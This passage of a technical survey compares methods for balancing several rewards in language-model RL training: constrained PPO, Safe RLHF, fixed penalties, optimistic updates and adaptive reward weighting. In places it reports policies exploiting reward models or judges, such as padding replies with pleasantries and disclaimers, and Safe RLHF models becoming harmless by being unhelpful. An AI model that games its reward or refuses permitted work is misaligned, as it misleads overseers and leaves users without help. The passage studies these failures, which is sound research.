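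The sigmoid also slows changes to the multipliers at the extremes. Each update depends on the slope of the curve, which is 0.25 at μ = 0 but only about 0.10 at μ = 2, so a high weight is slow to fall after the policy reaches the threshold. Momentum in the optimiser made this worse, and the researchers got better results with little or none. They also measured the shortfall from the rewards the policy actually received, because the value functions were too inaccurate early in training to show whether the policy was meeting a constraint.

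### Stopping at a threshold or returning to it

With an inequality constraint, the weight on a reward shrinks once the policy passes the threshold, but it never becomes negative. Nothing pulls the reward back down, so it may keep rising if it is correlated with another reward that the policy is still learning.

An equality constraint requires the reward to equal its threshold. The multiplier may then be negative, so the researchers replace the sigmoid with tanh, which ranges from −1 to 1. With multipliers of 2 and −2, the weights become 0.96 and −0.96, with the negative weight on intent, and the weight on staying near the initial policy is 2. If a token's only effect is to make an intent match more likely, the policy becomes less likely to write it, and the intent reward falls back towards 0.48. Under the inequality constraint, intent still has a weight of 0.12, so the policy becomes slightly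 more likely to write the same token.

Moskovitz and colleagues compared three constrained methods with ordinary PPO and with a method that penalises distance from the thresholds.

| Method | What training optimises | How it did |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | A fixed weighted sum of both rewards, with an adaptive KL penalty | Worse than the two best, and less stable in longer runs |
| PPO-SAT | The squared distance of each reward from its threshold, with fixed weights | Worse than the two best |
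| All-PPO | The weighted sum of both rewards, with each reward capped at its threshold | Respected the caps, but training was unstable |
| μ-PPO | Closeness to the initial policy, with each reward at or above its threshold | Second best at the end; intent rose past its proxy point |
| ξ-PPO | Closeness to the initial policy, with each reward exactly at its threshold | Best at the end, by a small margin |

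The researchers used ten runs to find the proxy points and allowed the same number to choose the fixed weights for PPO and for PPO-SAT, so the comparison was fair in that respect. They suspect that the constrained methods did better because the weights and the policy adapt to each other. Even if a developer knew the ideal multipliers in advance, fixing them from the start would not guarantee that training found the right solution.

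All-PPO maximises the rewards but not too much, which is perhaps the most natural way to express the idea. It did worse than the other constrained methods because its objective pushes each reward up while its constraint pushes that reward down. In one run, the multipliers and rewards swung back and forth throughout training.

Adaptive weights should also be less sensitive to the length of training. In a test with three random seeds, PPO and ξ-PPO trained for three times as long as the 128,000 steps for which their settings had been tuned, and ξ-PPO was more stable. A fixed weighting continues to push both rewards up after they pass their proxy points, whereas under ξ-PPO further increases in either bring no benefit.

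The thresholds need to be fairly accurate. When the researchers set both 10 per cent too low, the gold reward rose faster at first, because the policy soon met the constraints and could start moving back towards the initial policy, but it levelled off lower. A developer could mistake this plateau in true quality for the limit of what the policy can do. When they set the thresholds 10 per cent too high, the policy optimised the proxies past the point of usefulness without limiting KL. This happened because a threshold that the policy can't reach keeps its weight near 1, and when both weights are near 1, the mixed advantage puts almost no weight on staying close to the initial policy. Thresholds from the joint surface also gave better results than those found one reward at a time.

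### Searching for thresholds in a single run

Ten preliminary runs are practical with GPT-2 but not with a large model, so Moskovitz and colleagues tried to find the thresholds during training. They used the Nelder-Mead method, which searches for a function's maximum by comparing its values and doesn't need gradients.

With two thresholds, the search keeps three candidate pairs, which form a triangle. For each pair, ξ-PPO trains the policy until it reaches the thresholds, and the researchers then measure the gold reward. The search discards the worst pair and tests the point on the opposite side of the other two. Suppose the two better pairs of intent and METEOR thresholds are (0.46, 0.20) and (0.48, 0.22), and the worst is (0.42, 0.18). The midpoint of the better pairs is (0.47, 0.21), so the next candidate is (0.52, 0.24). If this candidate does well, the search tests a point further in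 the same direction, and if it does badly, the triangle contracts.

Some candidate pairs were impossible to reach, such as a very high METEOR score with a very low intent score. The researchers reduced this problem by starting the triangle near the initial policy's own scores and limiting each pair to an eighth of the run. When a new candidate came within 5 per cent of an earlier one, they reused the earlier measurement.

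The search got strong results from one run of 256,000 steps, which took about 20 hours on one graphics processor, whereas the ten preliminary runs would take about 1.3 million steps at the usual length. Some searches found the highest point of the fitted surface, while others stopped at a lower local peak. The researchers warn that the range of reachable thresholds was narrow, so the first triangle had a moderate chance of already containing a good pair of thresholds. They tested only two rewards, and more would make the search harder.

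The search reduces the number of training runs but still needs to measure the gold reward repeatedly. All of these methods depend on that measurement to find the proxy point where the constraint should hold each reward. Here the measurement was an automatic calculation that took little compute. With human judges, a developer would have to pause training at each candidate and collect ratings.

### Constrained PPO with a learned reward model

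METEOR and the intent match both compare a reply with a reference, whereas a more typical reward model is trained on preferences. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* includes constrained PPO as a baseline with reward models of this typical kind. The policy was Alpaca-7B, the gold model had 8 billion parameters, and the proxy reward models had 774 million, 1.1 billion and 2.7 billion. To set the threshold, the researchers trained several times without a KL penalty, noted where the gold reward began to fall, and used the most cautious value.

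They chose ξ-PPO, the best of the original variants, but replaced the tanh that bounds its multiplier with a cut-off at −1 and 1. Their runs had large batches and few updates, and tanh made the multiplier respond too slowly. The slope of tanh falls from 1 at zero to 0.07 at 2, so the multiplier slows down as it moves away from zero.

The constraint held the proxy reward near its threshold, as designed, but the gold reward kept changing. Training was also unstable, and response length varied more unpredictably than with any other method tested.

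A threshold fixes the policy's average proxy reward, but many policies have the same average. One may earn it with sound answers, and another with a mixture of weak answers and long ones that the reward model overrates. The same paper has evidence that responses with equal scores can differ in quality. In ordinary PPO runs, when responses were compared with the initial policy's answers, the proxy agreed with the gold model 72 to 76 per cent of the time if all the response's tokens were plausible given the reward model's training data, but only 58 to 62 per cent of the time if some were not. If a policy drifts from familiar responses to unfamiliar ones while its average score stays the same, its true quality can fall without violating the constraint.

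In principle, the KL term in ξ-PPO should limit this drift, since it favours the policy closest to the initial one among those that meet the threshold. An unstable multiplier weakens this effect because training never settles on that policy. The result comes from a paper that proposes a competing method, and the test used only one reward, so the baseline couldn't show any benefit from balancing several. Even so, the result seriously challenges the idea that a proxy point is a fixed number, because the point at which a reward stops being useful depends on how the policy reached it.

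### The same method with a safety threshold

Safe RLHF uses a Lagrange multiplier to make a model helpful without making it harmful. Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, describe its two learned scores, a reward r for helpfulness and a cost c for harmfulness. The policy maximises its average reward while keeping its average cost at or below a limit d, which gives the objective

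average of r − λ(c − d).

The multiplier λ rises when the average cost is above the limit and falls when the cost is below it. Safe RLHF also has a KL penalty.

The multiplier λ sets how much helpfulness is needed to offset one unit of harm. Suppose one answer has a reward of 3 and a cost of 1, and a more careful answer has a reward of 2 and a cost of −1. If λ is 0.2 and d is 0, the objective is 2.8 for the first and 2.2 for the second. If λ rises to 1, the values are 2 and 3, so training favours the careful answer. The preference switches at λ = 0.5.

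The developer chooses the limit in Safe RLHF as a requirement, so unlike a proxy point, it doesn't mark where either learned score stops being reliable. The policy maximises the helpfulness reward without a ceiling, so it can still overoptimise that reward. It can also learn to satisfy the cost model without becoming safer.

Pandit and colleagues argue that the cost model has a flaw of this kind. It learns partly from comparisons of which response is more harmful and partly from labels that say whether each response is safe. Five responses to a prompt give ten comparisons but only five labels, and the imbalance grows with the number of responses. If a harmless response appears beside several even milder ones, the comparisons can push its cost above the limit. The model also seems to react to keywords. For example, it scored a reply that recommended calling a locksmith as unsafe. A constraint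 based on the cost model enforces these mistakes too. Wachi, Tran and colleagues (2024), in *Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization*, report the related problem that models trained with Safe RLHF often become harmless by being unhelpful.

The limit applies only to the average cost, so individual responses can exceed it. If d is 0, nine responses with a cost of −1 offset one with a cost of 9. This hardly matters for a text-overlap score, but one dangerous answer in ten would be unacceptable in most deployed systems.

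### Guarantees for the average and for the final model

The mathematical guarantees for this kind of training mostly apply to an average over all the rounds. Moskovitz and colleagues acknowledge that neither the policy nor the multipliers are guaranteed to settle. But developers deploy the final policy, and Pandit and colleagues point out that developers can't get the guaranteed result simply by averaging a large model's parameters over training.

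The average over training rounds can be right even when every individual round is wrong, as a simple example shows. Let the objective be x times y, with x adjusted to increase it and y to decrease it. The solution is (0, 0). With a step size of 0.5, training that starts at (1, 0) moves to (1, −0.5) and then to (0.75, −1). The distance from the solution grows from 1 to 1.12 to 1.25, and each further step increases it by another 12 per cent. The points circle the solution as they move away from it. Smaller steps slow the outward movement but don't stop it.

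A reward and its multiplier can oscillate. The multiplier grows while the reward is below its threshold, so it is at its largest when the reward reaches the threshold, and the reward overshoots. The multiplier then falls until the reward has dropped too far, and the cycle begins again. Moskovitz and colleagues note that the swings are worse for thresholds in the middle of a reward's range. This is a difficulty for their own method, which uses proxy points as thresholds, because a proxy point usually lies below the highest reward the policy could reach. They also note that averaging several runs on one chart can hide the swings.

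### Replacing the multiplier with a fixed penalty

Pandit and colleagues remove the moving multiplier altogether. If J is the average reward and C is the average cost minus the limit, their policy maximises

J − λ max(C, 0),

with λ fixed. The penalty applies only when the average cost is over the limit.

Wachi and colleagues warn that fixing the multiplier in an ordinary Lagrangian is not always advisable. Suppose the policy can gain 0.8 points of reward for every extra point of cost. With an ordinary multiplier fixed at 1, the penalty for each extra point of cost exceeds the reward it brings, so the policy keeps reducing cost even when it is far below the limit, which produces needless refusals. With the multiplier fixed at 0.5, the reward always exceeds the penalty, so the policy goes far over the limit. With the new penalty and λ = 1, the policy benefits from reducing cost only until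 it reaches the limit. Any λ above 0.8 has the same effect, so the developer doesn't need to know the exact value.

The researchers prove a guarantee that requires no averaging. If λ is at least R/ε, where R is the largest possible reward, the best policy under the penalty has at least as much reward as the best policy that obeys the limit, and its average cost exceeds the limit by at most ε. To see why, suppose rewards lie between 0 and R. A policy that obeys the limit pays no penalty, so a policy that breaks the limit can beat it only by gaining more reward than it loses to the penalty. It can gain at most R, so its excess cost is at most R/λ, which is no more than ε.

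With R = 10 and a tolerance of 0.1, λ would have to be at least 100. The researchers instead use a moderate value that they chose by experiment, without calculating R. The theorem also describes the best possible policy, which PPO may not find. Like Safe RLHF, the method limits only the average cost, so it doesn't guarantee that any particular response is safe. The paper criticises Lagrangian training for lacking this same guarantee.

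Human judges compared the resulting model with Safe RLHF on 1,172 prompts, including attempts to trick the models into giving harmful answers. The new model won 59 per cent of the comparisons for harmlessness and 54 per cent for helpfulness, counting ties as half. However, the researchers had also replaced the cost model with a classifier trained on safe and unsafe labels, so the improvement could come from the classifier, the fixed penalty or both.

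Wachi and colleagues avoid a moving multiplier differently. They show that the ideal constrained policy is the ideal policy for helpfulness alone, with each response's probability multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its safety score. A developer can therefore train for helpfulness first and then for safety, using a simple method such as DPO for each stage. They report better helpfulness and harmlessness than Safe RLHF, starting from the same 7-billion-parameter model. The developer still has to choose how strongly the second stage should favour safety, which the multiplier was meant to determine.

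### Anticipating the next change

*Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (Li, Ju and Shroff, 2026) keeps the multiplier but changes its update rule. An ordinary update uses the current violation of the constraint. The "optimistic" update uses twice the current violation minus the previous one, which is a guess at the next violation.

Suppose a reward was 0.4 below its threshold in the last round and is 0.1 below it now. The ordinary update raises the multiplier in proportion to 0.1. The optimistic update uses 2 × 0.1 − 0.4, or −0.2, so it starts to lower the multiplier before the reward reaches its threshold. This reduces the overshoot that keeps the cycle going.

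Li and colleagues illustrate the difference with one prompt and two possible answers. The first answer earns more reward, but the constraint allows the policy to give it at most 30 per cent of the time. The initial policy already gives it that often, so it should ideally stay there. Ordinary updates oscillate around this solution without settling, while optimistic updates converge on it.

The final policy and multipliers provably converge to the exact solution if the policy can assign any probability to any response. For a neural network, they provably converge only to a region around that solution, and the size of the region depends on the errors in each update. The proof assumes that some policy satisfies every constraint by some margin. Safety constraints easily meet this assumption, since a model can refuse anything doubtful. The proof covers only constraints that require a reward to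 be at least some value, so it does not directly apply to ξ-PPO, which requires exact equality.

The researchers tested the method on a 7-billion-parameter model, using the reward and cost models released with Safe RLHF. They chose step sizes large enough to make ordinary training unstable. At these step sizes, the optimistic version met the safety constraint and kept a competitive reward, while the ordinary version became less safe. The test doesn't show how much difference the method makes at the smaller step sizes a careful developer would choose.

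Li and colleagues also scored the finished models with the same reward and cost models they had used for training. The results therefore show that the optimistic method solves the constrained problem more reliably, but they can't show whether training overoptimised the reward model or the cost model.

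## How do methods shift weight away from an objective that has levelled off?

Constraints need a threshold for each reward, and developers can find those thresholds only by measuring true quality. Another group of methods uses only information from training itself, so it needs neither the thresholds nor the measurements. Most of these methods shift weight away from objectives with little room left to improve and toward those with more.

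These methods address a problem with fixed weights. A reward that the policy has nearly mastered still varies a little between responses, and these small differences keep steering the updates. *SAW* (He, Bi and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with four responses to one prompt. In numbers that match its example, a nearly mastered reward gives the responses 0.94, 1.00, 0.97 and 0.97, while a reward that the policy has only begun to learn gives them 0.04, 0, 0 and 0. The first response should be reinforced because it is the only one that has made progress on the new objective. But the totals are 0.98, 1.00, 0.97 and 0.97, with a mean of 0.98, so GRPO gives the first response an advantage of zero. The second response gets the highest advantage, 1.63, because it scores a few hundredths higher on the nearly mastered reward.

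### Standardising each reward separately

GRPO adds the rewards together before standardising them, which loses information. Suppose two responses are scored on two pass/fail checks, and one response fails both. GRPO gives the other response the same advantage whether it passes one check or two, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the size of the gap. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) standardises each reward within the group before adding them, so passing both checks gives twice the advantage of passing one. It then standardises across the whole batch to keep the updates at a steady size.

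In the GDPO paper's tests on tool calling, mathematics and code, GDPO trained models better than GRPO did. In one mathematics run, the correctness reward began to fall after about 400 steps under GRPO but kept rising under GDPO.

However, GDPO also puts every reward on the same scale, no matter how small its differences are. In He and colleagues' second example, the nearly mastered reward scores the first response 0.05 below the group's mean, the second 0.05 above it and the other two exactly at the mean. Standardising turns these into −1.41, 1.41, 0 and 0. The reward still being learned gives the first response a standardised score of 1.73 and each of the others −0.58. The sums are 0.32, 0.84, −0.58 and −0.58, so the second response ranks highest. GRPO would have correctly ranked the first response above the second, because the raw differences in the reward still being learned were much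 larger.

He and colleagues describe the remaining differences in a mastered reward as noise. That description fits a score from a reward model or a judge, but it fits a pass/fail check less well. If one response in fifty has the wrong format, the error is real, and the developer has to decide how much it should count against the response's other qualities.

Giving the harder objective a larger fixed weight doesn't always help. Liu and colleagues found that when one objective is much easier than the others, the model often concentrates on it whatever the weights are. They had more success when they gave the policy the easy reward only if the hard one reached a threshold. For example, a short answer gets no reward for brevity unless it is also correct. This approach requires the developer to know in advance which objective is easier, whereas adaptive methods are designed to infer this during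 training.

### Weighting by headroom

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered*, propose a method called SA-MRPO, which keeps GDPO's separate standardisation and multiplies each reward's weight by

(1 − s)^γ.

Here s is the reward's saturation, which is its average over the current batch, rescaled so that the lowest possible reward is 0 and the highest is 1. The headroom is 1 − s. The exponent γ sets how strongly headroom affects the weights, and with γ = 0 the method is the same as GDPO.

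Suppose γ is 0.75, the format reward has a saturation of 0.95, and the correctness reward has a saturation of 0.40. The format weight is multiplied by (1 − 0.95)^0.75, or about 0.106, and the correctness weight by (1 − 0.40)^0.75, or about 0.682. If the two weights started equal, correctness now counts about 6.4 times as much as format.

Reweighting can change whether training makes a response more or less likely. For example, a response might have a standardised advantage of 1.5 for format and −0.5 for correctness. With equal weights its total is 1.0, so training makes it more likely. With the two factors above, the total falls to 1.5 × 0.106 − 0.5 × 0.682, or about −0.18, and training makes the response less likely.

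The exponent at which the sign changes follows from setting the total to zero. Let b₁ and b₂ be the headroom of format and correctness, and let a and c be the sizes of the response's weighted advantages, positive for format and negative for correctness. The total is

a b₁^γ − c b₂^γ,

which is zero when (b₂/b₁)^γ = a/c. Taking logarithms gives

γ* = ln(a/c) / ln(b₂/b₁).

In the example, a/c is 3 and b₂/b₁ is 12, so γ* is about 0.44. A developer who set γ to 0.25 would still reinforce this response. Wang and colleagues point out that the result applies to a single response's advantage, and that the whole parameter update does not necessarily reverse.

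SA-MRPO sets each reward's weight by its current level, regardless of whether the reward is still rising. A correctness reward stuck at 0.40 for a thousand steps therefore keeps its high weight throughout. The method also never slows training, because the final standardisation rescales the updates across the batch. If two rewards have saturations of 0.98 and 0.99, both weighting factors are tiny, but the updates are as large as before and the first reward counts 1.7 times as much as the second. With only one reward, the reweighting has no effect.

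### Weighting by spread

SAW (stage-aware dynamic weighting) weights rewards by how much they vary. It calculates each reward's coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation across the batch divided by the mean. Each reward's weight is its coefficient divided by the sum of all the coefficients. In the first four-response example, if those responses are the whole batch, the coefficients are about 0.02 and 1.73. The newer reward therefore gets almost 99 per cent of the weight, and the first response's advantage rises from 0 to 1.73. He and colleagues apply the weights to the raw rewards with GRPO and to the standardised advantages with GDPO.

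For a pass/fail reward with success rate p, the mean is p and the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)), so the coefficient of variation is

√((1 − p)/p).

This grows without limit as success becomes rarer, whereas the headroom factor can't exceed 1. *DVAO* (2026) uses each reward's variance within the group of responses to one prompt. For a pass/fail reward with success rate p, the variance is p(1 − p), which is highest when half the responses succeed.

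| Success rate | Headroom factor (γ = 0.75) | Coefficient of variation | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.99 | 9.95 | 0.01 |
| 40% | 0.68 | 1.22 | 0.24 |
| 95% | 0.11 | 0.23 | 0.05 |

When one reward succeeds 95 per cent of the time and another 40 per cent, the headroom rule and SAW's coefficient of variation give similar weights, favouring the second reward by 6.4 to one and 5.3 to one. The two methods differ most when success is rare. If one reward succeeds 1 per cent of the time and another 40 per cent, SAW gives the rarer one 89 per cent of the weight, while the headroom rule gives it 59 per cent. SAW's weights can also change abruptly. If a batch of 2,000 responses has no successes, the reward doesn't vary and gets no weight, but a single success gives it a coefficient of about 45. This is useful if the success was real progress, but risky if the checker made a mistake.

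The two rules can also weight a continuous score differently. Suppose a judge's scores average 0.40 with a standard deviation of 0.02. The coefficient of variation is 0.05, so SAW gives this reward little weight. The headroom is 0.60, so SA-MRPO gives it a lot, and standardising each reward separately then magnifies differences that may be meaningless. Here, SAW's rule comes closer to detecting that a reward no longer provides a useful signal.

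Neither formula works directly with an ordinary reward model, because its scores have no upper bound and an arbitrary zero point. Headroom is undefined without an upper bound, and the coefficient of variation depends on where zero is set. If scores have a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, adding 100 to each cuts the coefficient from 0.5 to about 0.01. He et al. acknowledge this weakness and suggest measuring scores from the lowest one in the batch, or rescaling them to a fixed range first, but leave both ideas for future work.

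### Weighting by the effect on other objectives

In *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025) set each objective's weight by estimating how much a training step towards it would improve all the objectives together. They first compute a gradient for each objective, the direction in which to change the model's parameters to raise that reward fastest. Their estimate, called the objective's influence, is the dot product of its gradient with the sum of all the gradients, which equals the squared length of its own gradient plus a term for how well it agrees with the others. At each step, the method multiplies the objective's weight by e^(c × influence), where c is a small constant, and rescales the weights to sum to one.

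Suppose a model has two parameters, and the gradients are (2, 0) for accuracy, (1, 0) for clarity and (0, 1) for conciseness. The gradients sum to (3, 1), so the influences are 6, 3 and 1. With c = 0.1, equal weights of 0.33 become 0.43, 0.32 and 0.26. Clarity ends up with more weight than conciseness, although their gradients are the same length, because improving clarity also improves accuracy.

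A reward that has levelled off often has a small gradient, so its weight shrinks relative to the others. Unlike SAW and SA-MRPO, which calculate weights from scratch for each batch, this method updates the previous weights. An objective that lost weight early regains it only if its influence later exceeds that of the others.

Lu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems with three pass/fail rewards, for accuracy, conciseness and clear step-by-step reasoning. The weight on conciseness soon fell to about 0.2, and most of what it lost went to accuracy. For each run, they averaged the results over the checkpoints on its Pareto front, those where no other checkpoint did better on one objective without doing worse on another. With the GRPO algorithm, adaptive weights gave 83.6 per cent accuracy in 650 tokens, while three fixed weightings gave 83.0 to 83.6 per cent in 831 to 861 tokens.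 With REINFORCE, adaptive weights gave 80.2 per cent accuracy, against 76.4 per cent for the best fixed weighting. With RLOO, adaptive weights gave shorter answers, but accuracy was a percentage point lower than with the best fixed weighting.

They also argue that fixed weights can't reach some good compromises. Suppose three policies are possible, with rewards of (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.45, 0.45). For any weights that sum to one, the balanced policy scores 0.45, while at least one of the extreme policies scores 0.5 or more. Weighted sums do have this limitation, but changing the weights during training isn't guaranteed to lead to the balanced policy.

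Lu and colleagues' second method keeps the weights fixed and multiplies the total reward by a bonus when a checkpoint extends the Pareto front. Under standard GRPO this should have no effect, because multiplying every reward in a group by the same number leaves the standardised advantages unchanged. But in one GRPO comparison they report 85.0 per cent accuracy with the bonus and 83.2 per cent without it. If their implementation of GRPO is standard, the difference may come from variation between runs.

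The gradient method is slow because it needs a separate pass through the model for each objective. In He and colleagues' tests with two rewards, it lengthened each training step by 159 to 189 per cent, whereas SAW added less than 3 per cent. The gradient method also helps little where objectives conflict. Lu and colleagues got only limited gains with Ministral-8B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, whose shorter answers were consistently less accurate.

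### Weights for each prompt

A batch-wide average hides differences between prompts. *Focal Reward* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) applies the headroom idea to rubrics, one prompt at a time. A language model compares pairs of responses to the prompt and scores them from 0 to 10 on each criterion. The method then averages each criterion's scores, giving the best responses the most weight, so that headroom measures how far even good responses fall short. It multiplies each criterion's weight by roughly the square of its headroom. If the good responses average 9 out of 10 for fluency and 5 out of 10 for following a key instruction, the factors are about 0.01 and 0.25, so the instruction's weight rises about 25-fold relative to fluency's.

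Huang and colleagues trained three Qwen models and tested them on six benchmarks. The better of their two variants raised the average score by 1.4 to 2.5 points over the best fixed weighting for each model. The method beat the best fixed weighting in all 18 model-benchmark pairs when GPT-4o chose the starting weights, and in 17 when the starting weights were equal. These results are better evidence of quality than the training judge's scores would be, but they don't show whether quality peaked and then fell during training.

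*GD²PO* (2026) addresses conflict between rewards instead of saturation, so a mastered reward that agrees with the others keeps its full weight. Suppose three responses score 1, 1 and 0 on one reward and 0, 0 and 1 on another. Liu and colleagues give this as an example of GDPO preserving differences that GRPO loses. GDPO does preserve them for each reward, but the standardised scores are exact opposites, so with equal weights they sum to zero for every response. GD²PO discards responses whose rewards disagree severely and scales down the updates for prompts where such responses dominate.

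*GPDPO* (2026) recovers some of the discarded information by comparing responses in pairs and learning from the pairs on which the rewards agree. In one run, its correctness reward averaged 1.63 late in training, compared with 1.42 for GRPO and 1.40 for GD²PO.

### Results on tool calling and summaries

He and colleagues trained Qwen models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters to call software tools. The format reward was 0 or 1, and the correctness reward ranged from −3 to 3, based on a comparison of the model's calls with reference calls. Under GRPO, correctness rose quickly and levelled off after 25 to 30 steps, while format was still near zero and improved only later. SAW therefore moved weight from correctness to format, and format reached its plateau sooner than under GRPO.

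The gains on a separate benchmark, the Berkeley Function Call Leaderboard, were small.

| Model and base method | Accuracy without SAW | Accuracy with SAW |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, GRPO | 32.55% | 33.53% |
| 1.5B, GDPO | 33.82% | 34.02% |
| 3B, GRPO | 36.27% | 36.35% |
| 3B, GDPO | 35.58% | 36.62% |

He and colleagues averaged four evaluations of each model. This reduces the noise from testing but not the variation between training runs, for which they give no figures. A plateau in a training reward may mean little. The correctness reward had levelled off early, yet the finished models failed about two thirds of a harder test.

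The second task was summarising Reddit posts, with Gemini 3 Flash scoring quality and conciseness, each out of 10. SAW raised the combined score from 18.20 to 18.80 with GRPO and from 18.80 to 19.07 with GDPO. Neither reward levelled off early, so the gain came from continually adjusting the balance between two improving scores. The same judge scored the summaries in both training and evaluation, so a policy that had learned to exploit the judge would also have scored well.

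### Results on mathematics and code

Wang and colleagues trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B with a pass/fail reward for correct answers and a reward for short answers. The length reward is 1 for answers of up to 1,024 tokens and falls to 0 at 2,048. They measured accuracy on four sets of mathematics problems, with the model always choosing its most likely next token and stopping after at most 4,096 tokens.

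| Method | Average accuracy | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|
| SA-MRPO (γ = 0.75) | 49.9% ± 2.1 | 856 |
| Untrained model | 47.8% | 2,212 |
| SAW | 47.4% ± 1.7 | 855 |
| Focal Reward, adapted | 45.3% ± 2.7 | 574 |
| GDPO | 42.6% ± 1.0 | 487 |
| DVAO | 40.0% ± 2.2 | 508 |
| GD²PO | 39.5% ± 0.8 | 478 |

GRPO scored 33.2 per cent, but its run also included a format reward and a KL penalty, so the comparison isn't like for like.

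After training, only SA-MRPO was more accurate on average than the untrained model, which used about two and a half times as many tokens. SA-MRPO's accuracy rose on three of the four problem sets but fell from 50.0 to 28.3 per cent on the hardest, the competition questions of AIME24. Training mostly taught the model to give shorter answers, and the methods differed in how much accuracy the model lost as a result.

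SA-MRPO's lead over SAW in this test is uncertain because SA-MRPO had two training runs, which scored about three points apart, and SAW had three. A separate evaluation with three runs of each method gives clearer evidence of a small advantage. SA-MRPO's correctness reward was 0.533 and SAW's was 0.510, with standard deviations below 0.01 and almost equal length rewards.

In that evaluation, raising γ from 0.25 to 1 increased the correctness reward from 0.476 to 0.540 and lowered the length reward from 0.986 to 0.899. GDPO scored 0.448 on correctness and 0.997 on length. So part of SA-MRPO's gain over GDPO comes from giving length less weight, which a developer could also do with a smaller fixed weight. At the averages SA-MRPO reached with γ = 0.75, its formula gives correctness about four times the weight of length. Wang and colleagues don't report a GDPO run with fixed weights in that ratio,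 which would have shown how much the adaptation contributes.

In other mathematics tests, with one training run per setting, SA-MRPO was more accurate than GDPO in 12 of 15 comparisons, by up to 5 points. In 10 of the 15, slightly more of its answers than GDPO's exceeded the length budget. On code, where the rewards were the share of tests passed and whether the program ran without errors, SA-MRPO passed more tests than GDPO on three of four benchmarks. On the fourth, TACO, it passed fewer tests and fewer of its programs ran without errors.

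Most of these rewards are rules that check an answer, a format or a length. Such rules leave a policy much less to exploit than a learned reward does, so the experiments measure how efficiently a model learns several objectives at once. They don't test whether reweighting prevents overoptimisation. If the reward that gains weight is flawed, the method may increase the optimisation pressure on it.

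### When the reward is corrupted

Wang and colleagues also tested what happens when one reward is unreliable. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on correctness and length, and set the length reward to zero for an arbitrary 10 or 30 per cent of responses.

An error like this can distort the weights set by a headroom rule. If the average length reward is really 0.95, zeroing 30 per cent of the scores lowers it to about 0.67. With γ = 0.75, the factor on length rises from 0.106 to 0.44, so training puts about four times as much weight on length even though the true reward hasn't changed. The false zeros also increase the spread of the reward, which can distort the weights set by SAW and DVAO.

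With 10 per cent corruption, correctness changed by less than half a point for every method, but the losses were much larger with 30 per cent.

| Method | Change in correctness, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| SA-MRPO (γ = 0.75) | −2.1 |
| SAW | −2.3 |
| SA-MRPO (γ = 0.25) | −2.7 |
| GDPO | −5.9 |
| DVAO | −10.2 |

Without corruption, training had raised correctness by 9.9 to 11.7 points, so DVAO lost nearly all of its gain. SA-MRPO may have held up better than GDPO because even an inflated factor of 0.44 gives length less influence than equal weights do. Each figure comes from a single run, so the order of the top three means little.

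The corruption was also mild. Whether a response lost its length reward did not depend on its content, so the policy had no pattern to exploit. A reward biased towards a feature such as confident phrasing would be a more serious problem. As the policy exploited the bias, the reward would look saturated and lose weight, even if the quality it was meant to measure had not improved.

### Slipping back, and headroom out of reach

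Wang and colleagues name two limitations of their rule. The first is that it doesn't protect an objective once the policy has mastered it. If two objectives conflict, a step that improves one can damage the other, and reducing the weight on the mastered objective makes damage to it more likely.

Suppose the length reward's gradient is (1, 0) and the correctness reward's is (−0.5, 1). A small step changes the length reward in proportion to w₁ − 0.5w₂, where w₁ and w₂ are the weights on length and correctness. With both weights at 1, this is 0.5, so the length reward rises, but with the earlier example's weights of 0.106 and 0.682 it is −0.235, so the length reward falls. As it falls, its headroom grows, which raises its weight. If nothing else changed, the length reward would stop falling when its saturation had dropped from 0.95 to about 0.76. A Lagrange multiplier would instead keep raising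 the weight until the reward was back at its threshold.

The other limitation is that the policy may be unable to raise a reward to its upper bound. In some of Wang and colleagues' experiments, the length reward is 1 only for an answer of zero length, so no real answer can reach the bound. Similarly, a correctness reward may level off at 0.40 because the model cannot solve the remaining problems. The rule would then keep favouring correctness over objectives that could still improve.

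### Concave transformations of the reward

A developer can get a similar effect without changing the weights by passing each reward through a fixed curve that flattens as the reward rises. The slope of the curve acts as the weight. For example, the logarithm of the sigmoid function has a slope of 1/(1 + e^r) at a reward of r, so a small improvement counts for 0.88 of its size at r = −2, 0.5 at r = 0 and 0.12 at r = 2.

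The implicit weight from a concave curve depends on the individual response instead of the batch average. This matters when a model occasionally fails at an objective it has mostly mastered. If 95 per cent of responses are safe, a headroom rule reduces the weight on safety for every response, including the dangerous ones. A concave curve discounts further gains in responses that are already safe but still penalises dangerous ones heavily. It has no such effect on a pass/fail reward under GDPO, because standardising a reward with only two values gives the same scores with or without the curve.

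In *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models*, Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues (2025) transform rewards with a curve based on the Inada conditions from economics, which describe a person who values the first piece of bread highly and each further piece less. With the settings they chose, a reward r above a threshold τ becomes ln(r − τ + 1), and a reward below it becomes 2(r − τ).

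Suppose τ = 0, and one response scores 3 for helpfulness and −1 for harmlessness while another scores 1 for each. Both sum to 2. Transforming only the harmlessness scores changes the totals to 3 − 2 = 1 for the first response and 1 + ln 2, or about 1.69, for the second, so training favours the second, safer response.

Maura-Rivero and colleagues used learned reward models, unlike most tests of adaptive weights. They trained Gemma 2B with separate reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness, and transformed only the harmlessness reward. Leaving out ties, a larger Gemma model preferred the result to that of a plain sum of the rewards in 75 per cent of harmlessness comparisons and 52 per cent of helpfulness comparisons. The model trained on the plain sum showed clear signs of reward exploitation. When asked about hot dog toppings, it replied with pleasantries, a smiley and a medical disclaimer,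 while the model trained with the transformed reward suggested onions, garlic powder and Sriracha. The paper gives examples of this behaviour but does not measure how often it occurred. Maura-Rivero and colleagues also searched for good settings for the transformation without a similar search over fixed weights for the plain sum.

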